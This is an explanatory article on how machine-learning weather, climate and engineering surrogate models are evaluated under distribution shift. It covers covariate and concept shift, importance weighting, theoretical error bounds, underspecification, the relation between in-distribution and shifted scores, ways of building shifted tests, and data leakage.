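# Testing Machine-Learning Models of the Physical World under Distribution Shift

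## Which models are meant, and what is a distribution shift?

A machine-learning model of a physical system learns from examples to predict how that system behaves. A conventional simulation divides the system, such as the atmosphere or the air around a wing, into small cells and uses equations for the laws of motion and heat to compute what happens in each one. A machine-learning model contains few or none of these equations. It has many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the model's outputs come close to the examples. The trained model usually runs far faster than the simulation, which is the main reason meteorologists, climate scientists and engineers have adopted such models.

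A distribution shift occurs when people use or test a model under conditions that differ from those in its training data. Examples include using a weather model trained on forty years of past weather to simulate a much warmer planet, and applying an air-flow model to a wing shape unlike any it was trained on.

### Four kinds of model

The most familiar of these models forecast the weather. One is AIFS-SUBS, built by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and 24 hours ago, on a grid with cells about 0.9 degrees wide, computes the change over the next day, and adds that change to the present state. The result becomes input for the next step, and about 42 steps reach the end of week six. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, put the energy for a 46-day forecast at about a 200th of what ECMWF's physics-based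 model needs, though that model also works on a finer grid, with 137 vertical levels to AIFS-SUBS's 18. Snell (2026), in a news item also titled *AIFS-SUBS*, reports that the model was supplying experimental forecasts by December 2026.

Such a forecaster is trained on a reanalysis. Stations, aircraft and satellites never cover the whole atmosphere at once, so forecasting centres combine their readings with a short-range forecast from a physical model to get a complete gridded estimate. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes this procedure as the starting point of conventional forecasting. A reanalysis applies the same procedure to past decades. The usual one is ERA5, which gives hourly values from 1940 to the present on a grid of about 31 km. The first instalment of its successor, ERA6, is likely at the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*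 (2026), so models are still commonly both trained on ERA5 and tested against it.

A climate emulator works in much the same way but serves a different purpose. An emulator is a machine-learning model that reproduces the output of a slower simulation, or an observed record. The Allen Institute for AI has built one called ACE, and several versions of it copy SHiELD, an atmosphere model from a laboratory of the US weather and ocean agency NOAA. For these versions, SHiELD is the reference simulation, the physics-based model that the emulator copies and that researchers check it against. ACE advances in six-hour steps, taking its own output as the next input, for simulated years or centuries. Such a run is called a rollout, and a century of it takes about 146,000 steps. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 775 simulated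 years per day on a single graphics processor. Climate scientists use these long rollouts to study the statistics of the climate, not to predict the weather on a given day in 2070. They look at the average temperature or the frequency of heavy rain, for example, and at how these change when greenhouse gas levels do.

Hybrid models replace part of a physics-based model with a machine-learned component and keep the rest. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) does this with the climate model ICON, using grid cells 80 km wide. Individual clouds are much smaller than that, so ICON needs a rule for how the growth of droplets, ice, rain and snow changes the heat and moisture of each cell. The paper replaces the conventional rule with a neural network trained on twelve days of a simulation with 5 km cells. The hybrid model ran stably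 for ten simulated years.

Engineers and materials scientists also use emulators, which they usually call surrogates. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Savarino and colleagues (2026), in *Airfoil2Vec*, used about 16,000 processor-hours to run 9,977 simulations of air flowing around 907 wing profiles, then trained networks to predict the pressure and velocity at any point for a given profile and angle. In materials science the slow calculation is quantum-mechanical, and the surrogate, a machine-learned interatomic potential, takes an arrangement of atoms and returns its energy. Both fields face distribution shift in practice. Designers look for shapes that nobody has simulated yet, as *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) points out, and *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026)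 cites significant errors at temperatures, pressures and compositions outside the training set.

### Training and held-out data

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the gap between the model's output and the training example. For AIFS-SUBS, the loss is a form of the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole set of forecasts with the one outcome that occurred. This score is proper, which means a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities rather than being overconfident or needlessly vague. Schloer and colleagues first trained the model on single 24-hour steps for 300,000 iterations, then on three-day rollouts for another 50,000. In these rollouts, the model's own errors enter its next input.

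AIFS-SUBS has about 230 million parameters. A model that large can fit its training examples closely without learning anything general, so researchers score it on data kept out of training. Schloer and colleagues held out 2007 to 2011. One year would have been too few, because skill several weeks ahead depends on events that recur only a handful of times a year. The five-year window also contains an El Niño and a strong La Niña, but holding out more years leaves less data for training. Other groups hold out the most recent years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) trained on 1979 to 2018, used 2019 to choose among saved versions of the model, and tested on starting dates in 2020 and 2021.

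Held-out data need not differ much from training data. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) includes a version of ACE trained on most years between 1940 and 2022 and tested on 2001 to 2010. The paper labels that decade out-of-sample but in-distribution. It is out-of-sample because the model did not train on it, and in-distribution because training years lie on either side of it and the climate of 2005 was similar to those of 1995 and 2011. A good score on this test rules out plain memorising, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform for 2080. For that, researchers need a shifted test, which uses data they deliberately choose to differ from the training data.

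### Many runs under one forcing

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, two runs of a climate model that start from almost the same state have different weather within a few weeks. Climate scientists therefore make an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in their starting state, in random draws inside the model, or in the version of the model. Suppose 36 runs all receive the same forcing, an outside influence such as a given amount of carbon dioxide. On a graph, their temperatures form a bundle of 36 wiggly lines. The wiggles, which differ from line to line, are internal variability. The forced response is the difference between the path of the whole bundle and the path it would have taken without the change in forcing.

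The temperature of run *i* at time *t* is Tᵢ(t) = F(t) + eᵢ(t), where F is the part common to all runs and eᵢ is the weather specific to that run. If the runs' weather is independent, averaging N runs shrinks the weather term by a factor of √N, so 36 runs reduce it to a sixth and five runs to a little under half. Clark and colleagues used 36 runs to see what SHiELD does when carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. Each run lasted 90 days and started a month after the one before. In the average of these runs, the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, cools from about 222.5 to 215 kelvin within roughly 60 days. To map the early response, they repeated the 36 runs from the same starting points without the extra carbon dioxide and took the difference.

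In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) requested five runs from each entry in a comparison of eight AI climate models. They add that reliably estimating the forced response may take more runs, and each additional run of a physics-based model takes computing time.

We have only one record of the real Earth. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, stress that this record mixes forced response with internal variability and that its forcings changed together. A reference simulation avoids both problems because researchers can run it many times and change one forcing at a time. However, agreement with held-out runs shows only that a model reproduces the reference simulation, which may itself be wrong about the Earth.

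### What shifts

A model takes inputs x and should give outputs y. In *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), x describes the atmosphere at some place and time, and y describes it one step later, where a step is between half an hour and twelve hours. The training examples follow a joint distribution p(x, y), and the cases in which people will use the model follow another, q(x, y). A distribution shift is a difference between p and q. Training makes the average loss small under p, but users care about the average loss under q.

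Each joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, here each kind of atmospheric state. The factor p(y | x) is the law that links input to output. If only the distribution of inputs changes, so that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x), statisticians call the change covariate shift ("covariate" is their word for an input). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the natural assumption where x causes y, which fits physics well. Mass, momentum and energy are conserved in every season and will still be conserved in a warmer climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that a change of season, like a change of climate, alters which states occur but not the rules by which they evolve.

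A shift can cause errors even when the law is unchanged. The standard remedy, set out in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026), weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that conditions common in use but rare in training count for more. Where p(x) is zero, there are no training examples to weight. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that p(y | x) is also undefined in such a region, so the training data cannot show whether the law there is the same. A physicist may be sure from theory that it is, but a network contains that theory only as far as it has learned it from examples or its builders have built it in.

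The other kind of shift changes p(y | x) itself. Physical laws do not change, so this may look impossible. It happens when a variable that matters is missing from the inputs. Call the missing variable z. What the model can learn is then an average over z:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | x) dz

Physics fixes the first factor under the integral but not the second, which describes how z happens to be associated with x. If that association changes, the relation between x and y also changes, even though the laws of nature stay the same.

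Carbon dioxide is the plainest example. If two columns of air have the same temperature, humidity and wind but one has twice the carbon dioxide, they gain and lose heat at different rates, and an hour later they differ. A model that lacks carbon dioxide among its inputs returns the same forecast for both. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) used a version of ACE without this input, so studying the effect of the gas required connecting the model to a physics-based radiation code, which computes heating rates for any chosen concentration.

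This second kind of shift is easy to overlook for two reasons. First, physical laws imply that p(y | x, z) stays constant when x and z together include every relevant variable, but it is easy to assume the same of p(y | x). Second, ordinary test data seldom reveal that a variable is missing. Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature rose together over recent decades, so a model that receives only the temperature can pick up part of the effect of carbon dioxide through it, and the two still rise together in the held-out years. Sometimes a variable is left out deliberately. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide as an input in their comparison because a model can use its steady rise as a clock to learn the dates of particular events, such as major El Niños. They accepted the loss of one capability to prevent this kind of memorising, and they hope to allow carbon dioxide as an input in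 a later phase.

The same physical change can therefore be either kind of shift, depending on the model's inputs. A sudden rise in carbon dioxide is a covariate shift for a model that takes the concentration as an input, but it changes the apparent law for a model that does not. A shift can also occur when only the description of the physical world changes. For example, Schloer and colleagues warn of a shift when a forecasting model trained on ERA5 starts from ECMWF's current operational analysis, which comes from a newer physical model on a grid of about 9 km.

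### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

Covariate shifts can require interpolation to conditions between those in the training data, or extrapolation to conditions beyond them. An earlier version of ACE was trained on climates in balance with one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide concentration, and its developers tested interpolation at three times that concentration. A model trained only on the historical record has to extrapolate when given oceans that are 4 kelvin warmer everywhere.

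Some shifts are new combinations of familiar conditions. When carbon dioxide quadruples abruptly, the ocean takes years to warm in response, so for a while the air has four times the carbon dioxide over a sea that is still cool. The version of ACE trained on balanced climates had examples of cool seas and of fourfold carbon dioxide, but none of the two together. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues call the ability to handle such cases compositional generalisation. Checking that each input lies within its own training range would not detect this kind of shift.

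These labels depend on the training set as well as the test. Oceans that are 4 kelvin warmer lie beyond the range of a model trained on the historical climate. For a model also trained on warm, high-carbon-dioxide climates, the same experiment is closer to a new combination, a warm sea under present-day air. The choice of x matters too. Beucler and colleagues find it plausible that, for a learned model of snow, today's snow across all latitudes and altitudes already covers the conditions of a warmer world. Sarauer and colleagues argue similarly that cloud processes depend on local temperature, pressure and humidity, whatever the season, and that their twelve January days of data cover temperatures from 180 to 320 kelvin. A globally unprecedented climate may thus consist largely of familiar local conditions. However, Sarauer and colleagues also report that once their network runs inside ICON,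 the two together produce states and feedbacks that were absent from the training data.

Some extrapolations are harder than others. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) holds out the fastest cases of two flows for testing. One is a thin liquid film under a rotating wafer. Its equations are linear in the speed, so faster rotation mainly rescales a known pattern. The other is a wake that sheds vortices, where a higher speed changes the dynamics.

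Researchers disagree about how much an evaluation should count performance under distribution shift. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues want greater emphasis on robustness to shift because climate emulators are meant to describe a future that their data do not cover. Beucler and colleagues set two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling: models must be stress-tested outside the training distribution, and forcings must enter a model explicitly enough for researchers to vary them independently. Henn and colleagues include runs with warmer oceans in their comparison but caution that no definitive truth exists for these runs, and that a poor result there may reveal little about a model's usefulness in or near the historical climate. A farmer using a forecast for next month and a planner using a projection for 2080 need different things from a model.

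## Why can a model with a good test score fail in new conditions?

A held-out score is the average loss over N examples that the model did not train on. As N grows, the score approaches the expected loss under the training distribution, p, which can differ from the expected loss under q, the distribution that users will meet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) note in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the training distribution. A model can therefore score well on the test and fail in new conditions, because the two results are averages over different cases.

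### Reweighting the test

Sometimes data from p can still yield the average under q. Write L(x, y) for the loss on one case, and suppose that the law p(y | x) is the same in both settings. The quantity users want is

E_q[L] = ∫∫ L(x, y) q(x) p(y | x) dx dy

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) changes nothing:

E_q[L] = ∫∫ L(x, y) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) p(y | x) dx dy = E_p[w(x) L(x, y)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

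By the importance-weighting identity, the average loss under q equals a weighted average of the loss under p. Statisticians apply the same weights to training examples, but here the weights correct the test score.

The correction can change which model a researcher picks. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve. The training inputs clustered around x = 1 and the test inputs around x = 2. They compared two scores for choosing among several ways of fitting the line. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn, led to a mean squared error of 0.356 on the test points, and the weighted version led to 0.077. The best choice in hindsight gave 0.069, of which noise in the data accounts for about 0.063.

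The identity needs p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. Writing L̄(x) for the expected loss at x, the full average splits in two:

E_q[L] = ∫ over p(x) > 0 of q(x) L̄(x) dx + ∫ over p(x) = 0 of q(x) L̄(x) dx

Weighted held-out data estimate the first integral. They contain no cases from the region the second integral covers, so the second could take any value. If 30% of the states in a warmer century lay outside the training data, we could not estimate the error on that 30% by reweighting the old data.

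Importance weighting can fail well before p reaches zero. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri consider training inputs that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a target with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. In a sample of m training points, the most extreme one lies about √(2 log m) from the centre, and its weight is of the order of m^0.99. The weights average 1, so they should add up to about m, and a few extreme points supply most of that total. In one of their classification experiments, the training spread was 0.3 times the target spread, and the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points. Importance weighting worked when the training spread was 0.75 times the target spread. For bell curves like these, the variance of the weights is finite only when that ratio exceeds about 0.71.

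### A ranking that flips

The share of rare cases in a test set can change which of two models has the lower average error. Suppose model A has an average absolute error of 1.0 K in common conditions and 4.0 K in rare ones, such as extreme heat, while model B has errors of 1.1 K and 1.6 K. If a share r of cases is rare, the overall errors are 1.0 + 3.0r for A and 1.1 + 0.5r for B.

| Share of rare cases | Model A | Model B |
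|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 K | 1.105 K |
| 4% | 1.12 K | 1.12 K |
| 20% | 1.60 K | 1.20 K |

A scores better than B on a test in which 1% of cases are rare, but worse when 20% are. The ranking flips at 4%, which is 0.1 / (0.1 + 2.4), where 0.1 K is A's lead in common conditions and 2.4 K is B's lead in rare ones. This threshold also depends on the error measure. If the same figures were root-mean-square errors, which must be squared before averaging, B would overtake A at about 1.5%.

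Importance weighting could in principle correct a test in which only 1% of cases are rare. To represent a future in which 20% are rare, each rare case gets a weight of 20 and each common case about 0.81. But only ten of 1,000 held-out cases are rare, so the conclusion that B is better would depend largely on those ten.

The same problem occurs in other AI benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) examined 25 popular benchmarks in seven domains and found that their mix of easy and hard questions often differs from the mix that evaluators care about. As a result, two models can have nearly equal scores on a benchmark but clearly different scores on the intended mix.

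### A ceiling on the error in a new domain

Theorists have asked how large the error under q can be when researchers know the error under p. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether tomorrow will be hotter than 35°C at some place, and it measures error as the share of wrong answers. Leaving out a term for the finite size of the samples, every model h in a given family satisfies

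error_q(h) ≤ error_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

The first term on the right is the error that an ordinary test estimates. The second, ½ d, is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree under p and how often they disagree under q. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two domains that any single model in the family can achieve.

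Let h* be that best joint model. The error of h under q is at most the error of h* under q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree under q. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate under p, which is at most the sum of their errors under p. Combining these three inequalities proves the bound.

Researchers can estimate ½ d from inputs alone, but they need outcomes from the new domain to check λ. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a large value does not show that a model will fail. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative when ½ d is close to 1. This happens easily with flexible models when the new inputs lie outside the training data, because two such models can agree on all the old cases and disagree on nearly all the new ones.

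The extra terms matter even when the physical law linking inputs to outputs does not change. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, for any method without outcomes from the new domain, an unchanged law does not guarantee success when only one of d and λ is small. In one example, the training inputs sit at odd multiples of a tiny distance, where the answer is always 0, and the new inputs sit at the even multiples in between, where the answer is always 1. The law is the same throughout and the two sets of inputs almost coincide, yet a simple threshold rule fitted to the training data gets nearly every new case wrong. Most physical relations are far smoother, which gives some reason to expect a small λ in practice, but that reason comes from knowledge of the physics and not from a test score.

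### Equal scores, different models

The term d measures how much models can disagree in new conditions, and training often leaves many candidates that agree in the old ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same held-out score. Which model it returns then depends on factors unrelated to how the model behaves in new conditions, such as the random numbers that set its starting parameters.

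D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and stay infectious for D days. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so data from those weeks determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But later, as susceptible people run out, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

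Neural networks behave similarly. The same team trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. A larger classifier, pretrained on far more data, did much better on the pixelated images, but its copies' scores still varied much more there than on the ordinary test.

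Researchers can tell two kinds of failure apart by training a model several times and comparing the copies on shifted data. If the training data favour a misleading pattern, every copy should learn it and fail in much the same way. If the data do not determine which pattern the model learns, some copies fail and others do not. Agreement between copies is only weak evidence that they are right, since they may all share the same mistake.

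Underspecification often arises when two inputs always vary together in the training data. Suppose the true relationship is y = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. The data then determine only the sum a + b. If the true values are a = 1 and b = 1, a model with a = 2 and b = 0 fits just as well. It also scores just as well on held-out data where x₂ equals x₁. Its predictions become wrong when x₂ changes and x₁ does not, as when carbon dioxide rises in a climate simulation but sea surface temperature does not.

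Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a more everyday example. If most pictures of cows include grass and most pictures of camels include sand, a classifier may treat any animal on grass as a cow. In a measured example from genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so each score used a different variant to represent each cluster. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Their performance varied much more on participants of other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

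A model still returns a value beyond its training data, and that value depends on the shape of the fitted function. In the example from Sugiyama and colleagues, the true curve falls across most of the training region and then turns back up. An ordinary straight-line fit keeps falling, so at x = 2 it is well below the true curve. A more flexible function would fit the training region better, but no data would constrain it at x = 2 either.

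A few observations just outside the training range can help identify which model will extrapolate well. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compared four candidate models by their fit to a short segment there, then checked whether the best-fitting model was also the most accurate further out. The success rate depended on √n · Δ/σ, where n is the number of points in the segment, σ is the noise, and Δ is the gap in the segment between the best candidate and its closest rival. When this quantity rose from 2.6 to 8.8, the share of correct choices rose from 75% to 90%. If the candidates' predictions differ clearly only much further out, Δ is small, and choosing between them takes a very large number of points near the edge of the training range.

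**Rollouts.** A rollout can create a distribution shift by itself, because only its first state comes from the reference data, whereas a one-step test starts every prediction from there. Suppose every six-hour step adds a small bias b to the temperature, and the model also removes a fraction k of any departure that has already built up. After n steps the departure is

b · [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ] / k

which levels off at b/k. If k is zero, it grows as n·b without limit. A bias of 0.001 K per step then becomes about 1.5 K in a year, since a year has 1,460 steps. If ordinary one-step errors are a few tenths of a kelvin, a one-step score would barely register such a bias, yet within a few years the model would be computing from states far outside its training data.

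Stanley-Clamp and colleagues distinguish stability, the ability to run for a long time without such drift, from robustness to a changed climate. They consider work on stability well developed and robustness poorly understood. Improving stability does not necessarily improve robustness. A model with a large k is stable because it pulls every state back towards the climate of its training data, and the same pull could suppress warming that the model should simulate.

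### When ordinary scores do predict shifted ones

These mechanisms show how a good test score can mislead, but not how often it does. Research on image recognition has produced strong evidence that ordinary test scores can be a good guide to performance on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, which turns percentages into positions on a bell curve. In many cases the models fell almost exactly on a line. For satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and test data from 2016 to 2018, the line accounted for 98% of the variance across 162 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off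 it.

The line usually lay below the diagonal, so accuracy dropped under shift, but the order of the models hardly changed. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory for this. Imagine two classes of points in d dimensions, each a round cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit transform, any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction satisfies

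Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks as 1/√d, because in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%, so their ranking doesn't change.

If models of the physical world followed such a line, ordinary tests would rank them correctly. Cases like models A and B would be rare, and researchers choosing between models could focus on in-distribution skill. They would still need a shifted test to measure the drop, but testing a handful of models would be enough to estimate the line.

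Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend. When models had to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, those with 95% accuracy on ordinary test data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On photographs with added random noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variance. This rose to 93% when the researchers matched the correlations between pixels in the noise to those in the photographs. The result fits the theory, which predicts a line when the shift rescales the existing pattern of variation but not when it changes that pattern. The theory fails if an adversary chooses the direction of the shift to hurt the tested models.

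Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found more exceptions, in which models with better ordinary scores did worse under shift. Choosing among such models by their ordinary scores will miss the ones that perform best under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, meaning inputs irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to make the correlation between the two scores negative.

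The objection concerns the choice of shifted tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the line to test sets that preserve the misleading associations. If the cows in the shifted test still stand on grass, a model that relies on grass keeps its advantage. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* argues that pooling many kinds of shifted example can also produce the line. Its method searches widely used benchmarks for subsets in which the line disappears, and finds them. A search designed to find failures will tend to find some, so the result matters mainly because the subsets are coherent in meaning, which a chance collection of hard images would not be.

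Much of the apparent conflict between the line and underspecification comes from the range of models compared. When ordinary accuracy runs from poor to excellent, the general trend explains most of the differences in accuracy under shift. But when 50 copies of a model differ by only a tenth of a point, ordinary accuracy is almost no help in ranking them, and which one does best in new conditions depends mostly on the scatter around the line. Developers of weather and climate models often choose between candidates whose ordinary scores are this close.

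Evidence from image classifiers may not carry over to emulators, which predict continuous quantities and often run on their own output. There is less direct evidence on climate emulators, and it suggests that the ranking of models can change with the test conditions. In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four networks that predict monthly temperature and precipitation from emissions, each emulating five physics-based climate models. When trained on 1850 to 2014 and tested on 2015 to 2023, ClimaX had the lowest errors throughout. On an unseen low-emission scenario, ConvLSTM did best. Its temperature errors stayed within about 4% of its baseline, while those of ClimaX rose by 30 to 135%.

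The percentages are hard to interpret because the baseline used a different scenario, which may have been easier or harder to predict. The change in which model did best does not depend on the baseline. However, Navarro and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the difference could be the kind of random variation between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues measured. Leaving a scenario out of training did not always increase errors. One network's errors fell by 11 to 25% on a held-out scenario with emissions between those of the others, but rose by about 28 to 69% on the one with the highest emissions.

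Stanley-Clamp and colleagues report a sharper trade-off for one component of a climate model, the calculation of radiation reaching the surface. They calibrated a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters on data from June to August, trained neural networks on the same data, and tested all the models on all four seasons. The formula's errors grew least from one season to another. But on the season used for calibration, it was substantially less accurate than every network, so it would have ranked last in an ordinary test. Its advantage is a small ratio between its errors in different seasons, and that ratio can be small even when the errors in both seasons are large.

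## How is a shifted test built, and how is the shift measured?

Researchers can build a shifted test by training a model on summer data and testing it on the other seasons. They can also hold out later years, regions, emission scenarios or extreme events. Some simulate systems with parameters the model didn't see in training, or alter the inputs. These methods change different things about the data, so a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

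### Ways to build the test

The simplest method holds out the most recent years for testing. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested three networks on 2015 to 2023, a period that includes some of the warmest years on record and that they also used in their 2025 study. This kind of test follows the real direction of climate change and gives a fair idea of a model's skill over the next few years. It is weak evidence about the model's skill in 2080, because a decade of warming is a small shift. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner report in *Beyond In-Distribution Skill* that the differences between seasons in ERA5 are larger than the shift climate change has caused so far.

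Later years can also be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to warming. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested Chronos, a general-purpose time-series forecasting model, on daily rainfall from American gauges. Its loss was lower on records from June 2024 onwards, which it could not have trained on, than on records from 2010 to 2014. A simple statistic of the raw series, computed without a forecasting model, also separated the two periods.

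Reanalyses have a similar problem, since ERA5 draws on far more satellite data in recent decades than in the 1960s. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, ran the weather model Aurora over 1969 to 2022. Its errors in near-surface temperature were larger in periods when the temperature distribution was further from a historical reference. This is consistent with warming degrading the forecasts, but changes in the observing network over those 54 years may also have contributed.

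Holding out a season or a region gives a larger shift from the same archive. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used ClimSim, a ten-year simulation of an unchanging climate. They divided it into four seasons within each of four latitude bands, trained on one season, and tested on all four in the same band. Keeping to one band matters because global data from December to February still include the southern summer. Errors tended to grow with the size of the seasonal shift. However, seasonal shift differs from climate change because day length and the height of the sun change greatly between January and July but hardly at all between 1990 and 2080, when carbon dioxide changes instead.

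A small held-out region can be a poor test. Many of the gauges that Yang and colleagues studied were absent from the Chronos training data, but half of these were within 39 km of a gauge that was in it, and such pairs often recorded the same storms. A larger split, such as training on the mid-latitudes and testing on the tropics, avoids this overlap. But it may reveal a weakness in predicting tropical weather that doesn't affect how the model would perform in a warmer Europe.

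Testing a climate emulator on an unseen forcing scenario is closer to its intended use. Navarro and colleagues also tested their networks on simulations of 2015 to 2100 under two emission pathways, SSP1-2.6, with strong emission cuts, and SSP5-8.5, with heavy fossil fuel use. The simulations provide reference values for every year, so the researchers could measure the error directly. But a new scenario may still fall within the training range. The two pathways start from the same climate in 2015 and take decades to separate, so an average over the whole century includes years that resemble the training data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues add that such studies usually use three or fewer scenarios, too few to show whether a good result reflects robustness or a convenient choice of scenario.

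To test whether a model can forecast an event stronger than any in its training data, researchers can delete the strongest events from the training set, as one experiment did with tropical cyclones. Because these events really happened, researchers can check the forecasts against observations. Removing only the days on which a storm reached the top category is not enough, because the storm's earlier, weaker days stay in the training set, along with storms just below the threshold. A fair test must also include ordinary days. If it includes only days on which an extreme occurred, the score is no longer proper, and a model that forecasts extremes every day will score well.

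With simulated systems, researchers can choose the physical parameters and starting states. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, did this for eight kinds of equation, including waves and chaotic flows. They varied how much the system changes from one frame to the next and how complex its starting pattern is, using five levels of each, which gives 25 test conditions. The training data cover three conditions: small changes with simple patterns, medium changes with medium complexity, and large changes with complex patterns. Six more conditions recombine levels from the training range, and the other 16 have at least one level outside it. This design lets researchers measure performance on new combinations separately from extrapolation, which a single average would mix together.

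The labels need careful reading because Chu and colleagues produced the larger changes by keeping fewer frames of the same simulations. The model has to predict further ahead at each step, but the physical parameters stay the same.

Finally, researchers can change the inputs artificially. In climate studies they often raise the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere, which is easy to do and isolates one change. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues call such tests physically unrealistic because real warming varies from place to place.

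*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. It uses optimisation to find small changes to Fiona's starting state that would send it along a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The storm is plausible because its starting state stays close to a real one, but no observation can confirm what would have followed from that state. The weather model used in the search also does not resolve a hurricane's core, and optimising for a violent storm may produce one that depends on the model's errors.

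### Leakage

All these tests assume that the model has no prior information about the withheld data. Leakage occurs when information about the test data enters training or influences which model researchers choose. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected surveys from 17 fields that found errors affecting 329 papers in total. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies of civil war in which complex models appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older method. After they removed the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that their running list of affected papers had grown to 648 in 30 fields by mid-2024.

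Pretraining is an important way for information about the test conditions to reach an emulator. In pretraining, a model learns from a broad collection of data before its developers adapt it to a particular task. Beucler and colleagues describe one such model, ClimaX, which learned from a mixture of reanalysis and climate simulations. Suppose developers pretrain a model on ten climate models' simulations of a high-emission future, then adapt it using only historical data. A test on the high-emission scenario is largely in-distribution, even though it looks out-of-distribution when we consider only the adaptation stage, because the pretrained parameters already carry information about how simulated climates respond to those emissions.

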